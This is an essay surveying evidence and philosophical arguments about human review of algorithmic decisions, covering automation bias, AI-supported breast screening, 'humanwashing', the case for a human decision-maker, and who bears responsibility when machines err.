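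Agarwal and colleagues show that double counting can make good advice harmful, while underweighting alone can't, because using a little good advice is still better than using none. In their experiment, the AI's predictions helped when the AI was very confident and did harm when it was uncertain. They conclude that unless radiologists can learn to combine the evidence properly, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who hasn't seen its prediction. That would leave many cases to people but give up the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the machine's answer and then decides.

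### Hurry and shortlists

A reviewer who gets 300 cases in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each, without breaks. The doctors in Everett and colleagues' trial spent more than ten minutes on each case, so they would finish fewer than 50 in a day. A loan refusal is simpler to review than a diagnosis, but 96 seconds is still too short to phone the applicant and ask about her income.

If the machine is right 99% of the time, about three of those 300 cases are wrong, and nothing shows which ones. A reviewer can agree with one click, but needs evidence to disagree and may have to argue with a manager. People who use AI agents face a similar problem when the software keeps asking permission to continue. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve.

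A reviewer who approves everything corrects no errors and overturns no right answers, so c and f are both zero and the final decisions are exactly as accurate as the machine's. But the organisation is paying for a review that changes nothing, which is the "quasi-automation" described earlier.

The machine may also determine much of the outcome before the reviewer sees anything. Suppose software ranks 200 job applicants and a manager reads only the top ten. She can choose freely among those ten, but if the software wrongly ranked a good applicant sixtieth, she can't correct the mistake because she never sees the application.

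A short list of suggestions can strongly influence the person who reads it. Xu and colleagues showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to the questions it was least confident about, with a brief explanation of each. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. Most of the gain came from questions the model had answered correctly, where people's accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points. Where the model was wrong, the improvement was small and could have been due to chance.

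The order in which the doctor and the AI give their opinions also matters. In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors who saw the AI's ranked list first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than doctors who saw it second. Following the list probably helped them because the AI was good at the task, but the same willingness to follow would have done harm in the Pakistani trial. If the doctor goes first, the AI may copy the doctor's diagnoses, which makes it less useful as a second opinion. In a sample of cases, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had access to them and 3% of the time when it didn't.

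### A division of work that succeeded

Swedish breast screening shows that people and AI can work together well when they do different jobs. Normally two radiologists read every scan. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned almost 106,000 women either to this system or to one in which AI sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

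Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, according to Sánchez. Gommers and colleagues also counted interval cancers, which appear between screenings, often because screening missed them. They found 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents this as a 12% reduction, but a difference this small could easily be chance. The safer conclusion is that AI-supported screening was no worse on this measure. Nobody has yet shown whether it saves more lives.

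A radiologist still read every scan, so the AI never cleared a woman by itself. The AI determined how much human attention each scan received, which could save work on the easy scans and direct the second reader to the risky ones. This is quite different from asking a tired person to approve 300 finished decisions. *AutoAnalysis* provides some broader support for dividing the work, since combinations of people and AI tended to do better when they handled different parts of a task. That is only a correlation, and those experiments may have differed in other ways.

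As Gommers has said, the results don't support replacing radiologists with AI. But the trial didn't test replacement, because no group of women had their scans read by AI alone. It found that AI improved on the work of radiologists, but didn't measure how much the radiologists contributed beyond what AI could do alone. Some screening already works without a specialist. Sánchez describes a trial of an autonomous system that checks people with diabetes for eye disease. Among 900 people, it detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without the disease.

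### Oversight as reassurance

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued in a 2022 paper that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. He wrote that oversight policies rest on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that if they can't, such policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government". *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) quotes him at length.

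Suppose a benefits agency wants to use an algorithm that is too unreliable to run by itself. Critics object, and the agency promises that an official will review every decision. The promise appears to answer the objection, so the agency buys the algorithm. If the officials then catch few of its errors, claimants may be worse off than if there had been no oversight rule, because without the promise the agency might have had to drop the plan. The officials may also be blamed for the algorithm's mistakes, a problem discussed later under responsibility.

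The evidence on accuracy partly supports Green. Reviewers do miss many errors, but they are most useful when the algorithm is weak, which is the situation he worries about. Even so, a reviewed algorithm can be more accurate than the algorithm alone and still less accurate than people deciding without it. If reviewers correct half of an algorithm's errors (c = 0.5) and wrongly overturn a tenth of its correct decisions (f = 0.1), review raises its accuracy from 60% to 74%. But if officials with enough time to decide for themselves would have been right 80% of the time, the agency should not have bought the algorithm.

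Wilson and colleagues make a similar criticism of the phrase "human in the loop". They call its use as reassurance "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are. The phrase doesn't indicate whether the person's involvement changes anything. Organisations may also have a legal reason to use it, because some European data protection rights apply only to decisions made solely by machine. Wilson and colleagues suggest asking for evidence of what difference the person makes, and regard the claim as probably humanwashing if there is none.

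### Making review work

Defenders of oversight reply that these failures come from bad arrangements, which organisations can change. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) accept that poor oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do it. Reviewers need to understand enough to recognise a problem and have the authority to act on it. That requires suitable training, software that shows when the AI is uncertain, and enough time from their employer. Gaube and colleagues also want other people to look for patterns across many cases, because a radiologist correcting one patient's report can't tell from it that the AI has been getting worse for months.

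Mitchell and colleagues propose adding deliberate friction to software to make users stop and think at important moments. They also recommend rotating reviewers and teaching them to recognise their own fatigue. These measures take time, and organisations usually buy AI to save time.

Some experimental evidence suggests that better design helps. A 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors six cases and let them consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained serious planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT was in general, along with a score and a traffic light showing how far to trust it on each case. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, though the trial was small and the true benefit could be anywhere from about 1 to 14 points. The warnings came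 from three other language models, so they will be less useful when the models share a mistake, as models from different companies often do.

Everett and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. They used the same cases as Goh and colleagues, and GPT-4 alone scored about as well in both trials, yet doctors gained 7 to 10 percentage points from the customised version and only 2 from the ordinary one. Everett and colleagues attribute the larger gain to their design. Experience with generative AI may also have contributed, since 32% of the doctors in the earlier trial had never used it, compared with 8% in theirs.

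An organisation can test whether its own reviewers help by mixing cases with known answers into their work, including some the machine gets wrong, and counting how many errors the reviewers fix and how many right answers they spoil. It should run the test under normal working conditions, since a reviewer who catches errors with ten minutes per case may miss them with 96 seconds. It should repeat the test whenever it installs a better model, because a reviewer who improved the old model's decisions may make the new one's worse.

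## Why might a decision need a person even if a machine would decide better?

A benefits office or hospital has an obvious reason to remove its human reviewers if it finds that they make decisions worse. Some philosophers and lawyers think there is also a reason to keep a person in charge, no matter how accurate the machine becomes.

Suppose a benefits office receives 1,000 claims for disability support. Officials would get 100 of them wrong and a machine would get 50 wrong. Machines don't always outperform people by this much, or at all. In this case, keeping the officials would mean 50 more wrong decisions, some of which would leave a disabled person unable to pay the rent. The main arguments for accepting the extra errors come from a computer scientist, three philosophers writing about weapons, two American law professors and a pope.

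### Judgement and a human life

After Joseph Weizenbaum built the chatbot ELIZA, the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues suggested that a computer could one day treat several hundred patients an hour. Weizenbaum was appalled and came to see his chatbot as a warning. In 1976 he published *Computer Power and Human Reason*, which Buchanan's review (1976) describes as a book about the immorality of giving computers tasks that only humans ought to do.

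Weizenbaum didn't think computers were too stupid for these tasks, and he saw no limit in principle to how intelligent they could become. His objection was about where understanding comes from. A judge or therapist has a body, was once a helpless child, and has probably loved somebody and feared losing them. Weizenbaum thought this history taught people things that they could never fully write down. His argument runs roughly as follows:

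1. To judge or treat a person well, one must understand human concerns from the inside.
2. People gain that understanding by living a human life, and can't put all of it into words or data.
3. A computer hasn't lived a human life, so it would decide on a basis that is alien to the person concerned.
4. Nobody should accept a decision on such a basis, even if it happens to be correct.
5. So people shouldn't give computers the role of judge or therapist, even if computers could fill it.

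Without the fourth step, this would only be a prediction that computers will judge badly. Weizenbaum accepted that they might reach correct decisions in some cases, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He compared a computer's rulings to coin flips. An innocent defendant acquitted by a coin flip has still been treated with contempt. But the comparison exaggerates what is wrong with the machine, because a coin is right only by luck, and a machine that gets 950 of 1,000 claims right must be responding to something relevant in them.

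Weizenbaum also argued, more cautiously, that people should not *now* give computers tasks that demand wisdom, because nobody *now* knows how to make computers wise. That objection would no longer apply if somebody found out how. Readers who quote him as saying that computers should never be judges are relying on his stronger claim.

He also worried about people who consider only how to reach a goal and never whether the goal is a good one. *Computer Power and Human Reason*, the University of St Andrews' teaching notes on the book, retells one of his examples. Some scientists wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam but didn't think a moral objection would be enough, so they suggested laying huge numbers of landmines instead. A benefits office could make a similar mistake by buying an extremely accurate machine to apply a cruel rule.

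### McCarthy's reply

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", reviewed the book under the title "An Unreasonable Book" and called it moralistic and incoherent. He wrote that using computer programs as psychotherapists would be moral if it cured people, but that computer science wasn't up to it, and maybe the psychiatrists weren't either. McCarthy's test is whether the patient recovers. By that test, if a machine would cure someone whom a human therapist would not, anyone who forbids the machine owes that patient an explanation.

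According to Weizenbaum, McCarthy had once asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and had answered "nothing". In the review McCarthy stood by this, provided that the question was about what people could *eventually* tell a computer, and especially if it was limited to things that one human can reliably teach another. Limiting it to teachable things is shrewd, because if a judge has wisdom that nobody can teach or describe, other people can't easily check whether it is wisdom or prejudice. But it also leaves out the knowledge that nobody can teach, which Weizenbaum thought was the most important knowledge a judge has.

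Language models have since strengthened McCarthy's side. They are trained on an enormous amount of writing about childhood, illness and grief, so they can draw on far more of what people know about being human than anyone could have typed into a computer in 1976. Human judges can also lack the relevant experience. A judge who has always been rich may have little idea what it is like to choose between food and heating, but few people would say that he must never decide a benefits appeal.

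McCarthy was less convincing about what counts as success. It is easier to tell whether a patient has been cured than whether a court's sentence is fair. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automated decisions rely too heavily on facts that can be put into numbers, and that this changes the decision itself. An office that wants to know how far an illness limits someone's life may end up asking how many metres she can walk. That distance is a proxy, as treatment costs were for illness in the hospital algorithm.

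### Reckoning and judgement

The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith made a version of Weizenbaum's argument that depends less on biography. In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he distinguished judgement from reckoning, the kind of calculation and pattern-matching at which computers excel. By judgement he meant careful thought "grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action" and suited to the situation. Judgement in this sense requires more than weighing reasons that no fixed rule settles, because whoever judges must also care about getting the world right.

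Suppose a hospital's software examines a scan and finds a tumour in a patient's left lung. The doctor remembers that surgeons removed this patient's left lung two years ago, so the scan must belong to somebody else. She notices because she is concerned with the patient and treats the scan only as evidence about him. The philosopher John Haugeland said that the trouble with AI is that computers "don't give a damn". Smith, who drew on Haugeland's work, thinks that software that merely reckons has no such concern and processes representations without being committed to the things they represent.

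Smith argued that existing systems didn't have judgement, and that nobody could produce it just by making them reckon better. He didn't claim that no machine could ever have it. He was happy to leave reckoning to machines, but he feared that people would rely on reckoning where a situation called for judgement, or would be so impressed by it that they came to expect only reckoning from each other.

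The scan example also shows a weakness in the argument. The doctor's concern for her patient matters partly because it helps her catch a mistake. A modern system that reads the whole medical record could catch it too, whether or not it cares. If the machine makes fewer errors, including in the strange cases where Smith expected it to fail, somebody who still prefers the doctor must value her concern for its own sake. Most patients probably do to some extent, but it is much less clear whether they value it enough to accept twice the risk of a wrong diagnosis.

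### Acting for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser (2015) tried to find an objection that would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake. Their paper, *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, is about weapons. It first argues that nobody can reduce moral judgement to a list of rules, so machines that follow rules will make moral mistakes. Then it supposes that they don't:

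1. When a decision is morally serious, it matters whether the one who decides acts for the right reasons, as well as whether the decision is right.
2. To act for a reason, one has to see some fact as counting in favour of the action.
3. Machines don't see facts as counting in favour of anything.
4. So there is a moral objection to letting a machine make serious decisions, even if it always decides correctly.

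They support the first step with an imaginary soldier who joins the army because he wants to kill people of a certain race. He obeys every order and kills only legitimate targets, exactly as a decent soldier would, but most people would still be uneasy about sending him. Purves and his colleagues also imagine a sociopathic soldier who feels no hatred but isn't moved by moral reasons at all, and they think a machine resembles him. Jenkins and Purves (2016) point out in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI* that people will increasingly hand machines other morally important decisions, including how to share out benefits and burdens. The benefits office is an example.

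The racist soldier supports the argument less well than the sociopath does, because he acts for a bad reason and a machine acts for no reason. The sociopath is more like a machine, but people may be uneasy about him because they expect him to do something dreadful one day. That expectation is hard to remove just by stipulating that he won't.

The best reply to the view that moral reasons must move whoever decides is that many conscientious officials would fail this test. Suppose a rule denies support to anyone with savings above €16,000, and an official refuses a man who has €16,200. She may think the rule is mean, but she refuses him because the regulation requires it, or because she has 40 files to finish by five o'clock. The German sociologist Max Weber thought that bureaucracy worked best when officials kept love, hatred and every other personal feeling out of their work. The public would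 complain if officials began to decide claims according to their own consciences.

The claimant may not lose anything either. Immanuel Kant described a shopkeeper who charges a child the fair price only because cheating is bad for business. Kant thought the shopkeeper's honesty had no moral worth. But the child has nothing to complain about. A disabled woman who receives the right amount of money from a machine seems to be in the same position.

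A defender can answer that the official, unlike the machine, could respond to a moral reason. If the rule produced something monstrous, she could refuse to sign. The difference is real, and some officials have refused. But it changes the argument, because the official's value would then lie in her readiness to step in on rare occasions. That value depends on how often officials do step in and how often they are right to.

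Purves and his colleagues described their objection as a *pro tanto* reason, meaning that it always counts against using the machine but other reasons can outweigh it. They said one such reason could be that the machine made significantly fewer mistakes than people.

### Judges who could be judged

Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson based their argument on equality between citizens. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), they held that the people who judge in a democracy should be open to the same kind of judgement themselves. A juror who convicts a neighbour of drunk driving might one day be in the dock, with the neighbour on the jury. The argument can be set out like this:

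1. Citizens of a democracy are equals, so none of them should have the power to judge others without being exposed to the same power.
2. Human judges and jurors are exposed to it, because they could end up on the other side of the courtroom.
3. A machine could never be in the position of the person it judges.
4. So some judgements should remain with people, even if machines would make them better.

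Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, call this a "deontic" reason, one of duty or right that doesn't depend on consequences. They say it would still hold if machines became superior "in every utilitarian sense". People already accept reasons like this in elections. Even if an algorithm could choose better governments than voters do, most citizens of a democracy wouldn't give up the vote, because choosing their government together is part of what makes them equals.

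People who judge others often have little real chance of being judged in the same way. A male judge will never face a decision about his own pregnancy, and a judge with a large pension is unlikely to be tried for stealing groceries. Disability benefits fit Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's argument better, since any official could have a stroke and need the benefit she has refused someone else.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, accepts that role-reversibility is necessary when judges are human, but denies that it must also be necessary for AI judges. It serves other ends, which AI judges might achieve in another way. For example, human judges can favour their own class, and role-reversibility gives them a reason not to, because they know the same law applies to them. A machine belongs to no class, but the people who choose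 its data and cut-offs do, so a believer in role-reversibility might reasonably insist that ministers and software engineers be subject to the machine on the same terms as everybody else.

### Huq's reply

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, makes the most thorough case against a general right to a human decision. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) argues that, since people design every machine, the right has to mean that a person reviews the case after the machine has classified it. Huq finds none of the usual reasons for entitling people to that review good enough.

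One answer is that having a person decide respects the dignity of those affected, but Huq points out that facing a human official can itself be undignified. An applicant for welfare may have to describe her failings to a powerful stranger who has only a few minutes for her and may dislike her. She might prefer a machine that doesn't judge her character. Huq suggests that welfare recipients could be especially likely to prefer this, because they already suffer from stigma.

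Another answer is that only a person will listen to what the machine has missed. Huq takes an example from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. An Arkansas woman called Catherine Taylor was refused housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and the mistake was discovered only when one conscientious official looked into it. Huq doesn't deny that the official did good, but he says that a right of appeal would also be open to people whom the machine had correctly refused, whom he calls "Elizabeth Taylors". Some of them would persuade the reviewer and receive money that a needier person could have had. Wealth and education may also affect who appeals. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, a shorter statement of Huq's view, argues that letting students appeal individual exam grades would tend to make the outcome more regressive.

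He also describes what happened when American federal judges regained discretion over sentencing. They had to follow sentencing guidelines, which Huq treats as a very simple algorithm, until the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in 2005. Differences between judges' sentences then rose sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. Huq admits that judges may have been matching sentences to people more carefully, but he doubts it.

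Huq proposes that people are owed "a well-calibrated machine decision". He means that the machine shouldn't rely on flawed data, that it should meet the usual standards of its industry, and that auditors should check how it behaves in practice. This is broader than the statistical meaning, in which a model is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the claimants to whom it gives an 80% chance of qualifying do qualify. Under Huq's proposal, a woman whose claim the machine wrongly refused couldn't complain merely because of that error, but she could if the machine was systematically bad at recognising her illness.

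Repairing a flawed machine would often help more people than an appeal would. But Huq's proposal does little for someone who gets a wrong decision from a machine that is working properly. *A Right to a Human Decision* compares her to an innocent person convicted after a fair trial, but courts let convicted people appeal, so the comparison also supports giving her an appeal. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) offers her more. It proposes that people have a right to be treated as possible exceptions, and that whether a rule respects this right depends on how far it considers the individual, how uncertain it is and how much harm it could do. An office could meet that standard without involving a person, by having the machine request more information before refusing anyone in a doubtful case.

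Huq applies his conclusion only to decisions that the state makes in large numbers and for which it has plenty of past data, such as bail and welfare. He says machines aren't suitable for decisions with an ethical element, at least "until it is possible to settle morals by machine", and he thinks many questions in ordinary trials have one. Weizenbaum could have agreed with much of that.

He also leaves the argument from equal standing partly unanswered. In a footnote, he considers the claim that a state is legitimate only if citizens take part personally in decisions about them. He says he can't fully refute it without a complete theory of legitimacy, but doesn't find it compelling. Error rates give someone who does no reason to change their mind. But that person has the harder task of explaining why equality requires a human official in a benefits office, where the claimant has no power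 over the official and will probably never swap places with her.

### Mercy

In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV issued *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical, which is a formal letter of Catholic teaching. In paragraphs 97 to 107 it appeals to mercy and moral responsibility, and it also lays down a rule that people should not leave lethal or irreversible decisions to machines. An argument from those two ideas can be put as follows:

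1. Some decisions about people should leave room for mercy, which means treating somebody better than they deserve.
2. Only someone who is morally responsible for a decision can show mercy in making it.
3. A machine is not morally responsible for anything.
4. So a person should make those decisions.

The argument from mercy doesn't depend on religious belief. In a lecture described in UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Brennan-Marquez said that justice concerns what people deserve, while mercy is undeserved by definition and legal rules can't fully explain it. Machines might therefore make outcomes more just without being able to make them merciful. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez go further and call mercy impossible to automate "even in principle". They connect it with role-reversibility, because a judge who can imagine being on trial will find it easier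 to be merciful.

Mercy is hard to program. Suppose a woman's carelessness led an office to overpay her by €2,000, and the office has a right to the money back. An official hears that her son has just died and lets her keep it. If the office then programs its machine to cancel the debt of anyone who has lost a child in the past year, the next bereaved parent is entitled to the cancellation under a rule, so it is no longer mercy.

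But mercy can be granted to a whole group at once. On his first full day as president, in January 1977, Jimmy Carter pardoned people who had evaded the draft during the Vietnam War. He didn't consider them one by one, and a computer could have done the clerical work of checking who qualified. A person had to decide to be merciful, but didn't have to decide each case. So "mercy cannot be automated" is true at most of mercy that responds to a particular person's story.

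### Who gets the mercy?

An official who is free to be kind can also favour people she likes. *Mercy in Extremis, In-Group Bias, and Stranger Blindness* argues that people find it harder to see when a stranger merits mercy, and that they tend to put their own group first when they feel threatened or resources are scarce. One of its case studies is a New Orleans hospital where staff probably euthanised several patients after Hurricane Katrina. A benefits office is much calmer, but it too has less money than people need.

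Some legal philosophers object to mercy even when it isn't biased. Gray (2024), in *Mercy in Context*, quotes Jeffrie Murphy, who called mercy a vice and "a product of morally dangerous sentimentality", and names Martha Nussbaum and Antony Duff among its defenders. Huq argues that because nobody is entitled to mercy, it is "a poor foundation" for a right to a human decision. He adds that mercy has become rare even in criminal justice, where the case for it is strongest, and he sees no reason why anyone wanting to revive it would start with algorithms.

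A defender of mercy can accept requiring officials to record their acts of mercy so that auditors can check whether, for instance, white claimants receive more of them. This would expose some of the prejudice, but it would also tend to turn mercy into a policy, because an official who has to justify each exception will soon look for a rule to cite.

Removing the religious premises weakens the argument in a more basic way. Christians believe that God has shown them mercy and that they therefore owe it to others. In one of Jesus's parables, a king cancels a servant's enormous debt, then punishes him for refusing to cancel a fellow servant's small debt. Without that belief, mercy may be admirable, but it is hard to show that an official owes it to anyone, and hard to justify 50 more wrong decisions to preserve an option. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez's appeal to role-reversal is probably the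 best secular substitute. An official who realises that she could easily have been the claimant has a reason to be gentle, though a weaker one than a debt to God.

Caution is a reason for an extra check when nobody can undo a mistake, but it does not by itself justify the rule about irreversible decisions. Suppose a court must decide whether to take children from their parents permanently, and that people would be wrong in 10% of cases and a machine in 5%. Each additional mistake is worse because nobody can undo it, so caution by itself favours the machine. Anyone who still wants a judge to decide has to rely on moral responsibility. They might say that whoever takes away a child must be able to feel the weight of doing it, to hesitate, and to face the parents afterwards. This is a claim about what the parents are owed, and it does not depend on believing in God or on the judge being as accurate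 as the machine. The encyclical also applies the rule to lethal decisions, which raises further questions about war and about who is to blame when a machine kills.

### What 50 more mistakes would have to buy

Choosing officials over the machine in the benefits office changes who is wronged, as well as adding 50 mistakes. If officials and the machine make their mistakes independently, both would get the same 5 or so of the 1,000 claims wrong. Only the officials would get about another 95 wrong, and only the machine about another 45. Choosing the officials therefore spares about 45 people and harms about 95 others, who could most reasonably ask what their loss was for.

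One possible answer is that every claimant gains something from having a person decide. Call the value of that gain v, and the harm of a wrong decision h. The officials are then the better choice if

1,000 × v > 50 × h

or in other words if v is more than a twentieth of h. If a wrong decision costs a claimant €6,000, having a person decide must be worth more than €300 to the average claimant. Put differently, she would have to prefer a 10% risk of error from a person to a 5% risk from a machine. Some people might, perhaps because they want to tell somebody their story. Others would choose the machine because they would rather not tell anyone. An office could ask them, and could even let each claimant choose.

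The right-reasons argument looks too weak to justify this many extra wrong decisions. A supporter would have to say that a correct decision made for no moral reason is more than a twentieth as bad as a wrong one. That is hard to defend to someone who can't pay the rent because of a wrong decision, particularly if the officials were only following the rules anyway.

Weizenbaum's argument leads to far fewer extra mistakes because it doesn't cover every claim. Suppose 900 of the claims depend on fixed rules about age and income, while 100 call for judgement, such as whether a man had a good reason to miss a medical examination. If the error rates are the same for both kinds of claim, the machine gets 45 of the 900 wrong and officials get 10 of the 100 wrong. That makes 55 mistakes, 5 more than if the machine decided every claim. Somebody who thinks it matters that those 100 claims are decided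 by a person who has lived a human life could accept the 5 extra mistakes without being careless about the people who lose out.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would probably reject the calculation, since they don't think a reason of right has to outweigh anything. Yet democracies do consider the expense of equal standing. They pay for juries in serious criminal trials but not in disputes over parking fines. Anyone who wants a person to decide disability claims has to explain why those claims are more like the trial than the fine. The best answer may be that the state is judging whether a person is telling the truth about her own body, which is more personal than judging whether her car was on a yellow line.

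The number of mistakes officials make depends partly on whether merciful decisions count as mistakes. Auditors who compare each decision with the rules will record an error whenever an official knowingly pays someone who falls just outside them. Suppose 30 of the officials' 100 errors were merciful payments of this kind. Someone who approves of such payments would count only 70 errors, 20 more than the machine's 50. But that person would also have to look at who received the 30 payments. If most of them went to claimants who reminded the officials of their own parents, the auditors were right to call them errors.

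## Who is responsible when a machine decides?

Suppose the benefits office hands its 1,000 claims to the machine, and one of the 50 people it wrongly refuses or underpays is a woman too ill to work. She may want to get her money, hear an explanation, or see somebody punished. The office can pay her even if nobody did anything wrong, but it would be unfair to punish an official who could not have known about the mistake.

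A responsibility gap occurs when a machine causes harm and nobody can fairly be blamed for it. Philosophers disagree about whether such gaps exist, and about whether they would be a reason to leave decisions to people.

### Control and foresight

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the ordinary idea that people deserve blame only if they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently. This is easy to apply to simple products. Someone who burns down the house while using a candle is normally responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Users know what a candle should do, so they can control it, and that control makes them responsible.

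Matthias thought learning machines break this connection. He imagined a Mars rover that films the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was, and uses those records to choose its route. One day it drives into a hole. The operator did not tell it to go there. The programmer wrote a sensible algorithm, and the rover applied it to terrain it had seen only after landing. Blaming the rover would be pointless, so there is nobody to blame for the accident.

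Matthias argued that programmers gradually lose control. A programmer who writes explicit rules can find and correct a faulty one, but one who trains a neural network can't look up what it has learned and can only try it on examples. If the system keeps learning while people use it, earlier tests may no longer describe how it behaves. Such a system learns by trial and error, so some mistakes are part of how it works.

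Matthias also considered having a person check every decision. One of his examples was software that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsies, designed for places with no experienced pathologist. Requiring a pathologist to confirm each diagnosis would defeat its purpose. He concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face the responsibility gap.

The cancer software is a weak example of a responsibility gap, though. Its programmers deliberately accepted more false alarms to miss fewer cancers, so they knew that some healthy people would get frightening news. Matthias replied that a statistic about a machine's overall performance doesn't guarantee against a particular error, and so doesn't settle who is responsible for it. But people often answer for risks they foresaw only as statistics. A company that knows one in 10,000 of its kettles will catch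 fire can't excuse itself by saying it didn't know which ones.

### Sparrow's bomber

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) gives the best-known version of the problem. In its example, an aircraft controlled by AI bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned, and the AI had a reason for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, so Sparrow asks who should face trial when an AI does it.

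The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets. Even if they didn't, a machine that learns from experience can make choices they didn't predict or control. Sparrow compared blaming the programmers for these choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The commander seems a better candidate, because armies already hold officers responsible when an artillery shell lands in the wrong place. Sparrow accepted this for existing weapons. But a shell doesn't choose its target, and the more a machine really chooses, the less the commander controls what happens.

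The remaining candidate is the machine itself. Sparrow thought that people could hold it responsible only if they could punish it, and that punishment has to involve suffering. The suffering would have to be real enough for people to feel they had wronged the machine if it turned out to be innocent. He doubted that any machine would ever meet this condition. If one did, losing it in battle would be as bad as losing a soldier, which would defeat the purpose of sending it.

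He compared such weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commanders' control but too young to bear full responsibility. He also argued that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, because killing people when no one is responsible treats them "like vermin". He therefore concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

Sparrow's argument depends on what it means for a machine to choose, which he admitted he had left "somewhat mysterious". If it means only that nobody can predict the machine's behaviour in detail, the machine is still comparable to artillery and the commander is responsible. The argument applies only to a machine with something like aims of its own. A benefits machine that misreads a doctor's letter is much more like an artillery shell than a machine of that kind.

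### Wanting someone to punish

Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), separated compensation from punishment. When a drunk driver hits a pedestrian, the same person causes the injury, deserves the blame, pays the damages and goes to prison. When a robot causes the injury, these can come apart. The law can make a manufacturer pay without proof of fault, or an insurance fund can pay instead. Punishment is harder to reassign, because it is fair only if the person deserves it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

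1. When someone suffers a serious harm, people look for a culprit who deserves punishment.
2. Robots will cause more harm as they take on more work, even if they are safer than people at each task.
3. Robots can't deserve punishment, and often their makers won't either, because they neither intended the harm nor took reckless risks.
4. So people will often want to punish somebody when nobody deserves it.

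Danaher called this the retribution gap. He wasn't objecting to robots, but he feared that people would pick scapegoats.

Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, tested people's reactions to a version of Sparrow's story. In their study, 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany read about a general who sent out an aircraft that then bombed surrendering soldiers. Some read that a human pilot flew the aircraft, and others that an AI system did. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the AI less morally responsible than the human pilot, but still above the midpoint on average. They held the general more responsible for sending the AI than for sending the human. The average rating for the general and the pilot, human or AI, was about the same in both versions.

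So people do look for someone to blame, as Danaher expected, but they are also willing to blame software, which most philosophers consider a mistake. Companies could exploit this, because customers who blame a program may never blame the firm that sold it. But the experiment used only one story, and some participants may have called the AI "morally responsible" without believing that it deserved punishment.

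### Denying the gap

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues that mach**decisions** leave no gap in responsibility. Danaher (2022) summarises the reasoning in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*. If a human was at fault, people can blame that human, and there is no gap. If no human was at fault and the machine isn't a suitable target for blame, then nobody deserves blame and it is a mistake to demand a culprit. Similarly, nobody thinks there is a responsibility gap when lightning burns down a house, even if the family badly wants someone to blame.

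This is a strong reply to anyone who insists that somebody must deserve punishment. It is a weaker reply to the woman who lost her benefits, because an office chose to install the machine, whereas nobody decides that lightning will strike. Even if nobody there deserves blame, she can reasonably expect the office to explain itself.

Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, reject Matthias's starting point. They call control and knowledge a "red herring" because people manage to hold one another responsible even though cognitive science shows that they, too, have limited control over their actions and limited knowledge of why they perform them.

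The philosopher Christian List suggests treating some AI systems as responsible in the way corporations are. Danaher's earlier paper gives a reason to doubt that this would satisfy anyone. After the 2008 financial crisis, many people wanted individual bankers punished, and fining the banks wasn't enough for them.

### Holding the deployer responsible

Other critics say that whoever puts a machine to work is responsible for what it does. Danaher describes a version of this argument by the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci. If a hospital's managers divided a budget among treatments for different illnesses themselves, they would be responsible for the result, and Di Nucci sees no reason why they should escape responsibility by having a machine do it. Sven Nyholm similarly argues that supervisors can be responsible for the people they direct without controlling every movement, and that people can be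 responsible for machines in the same way.

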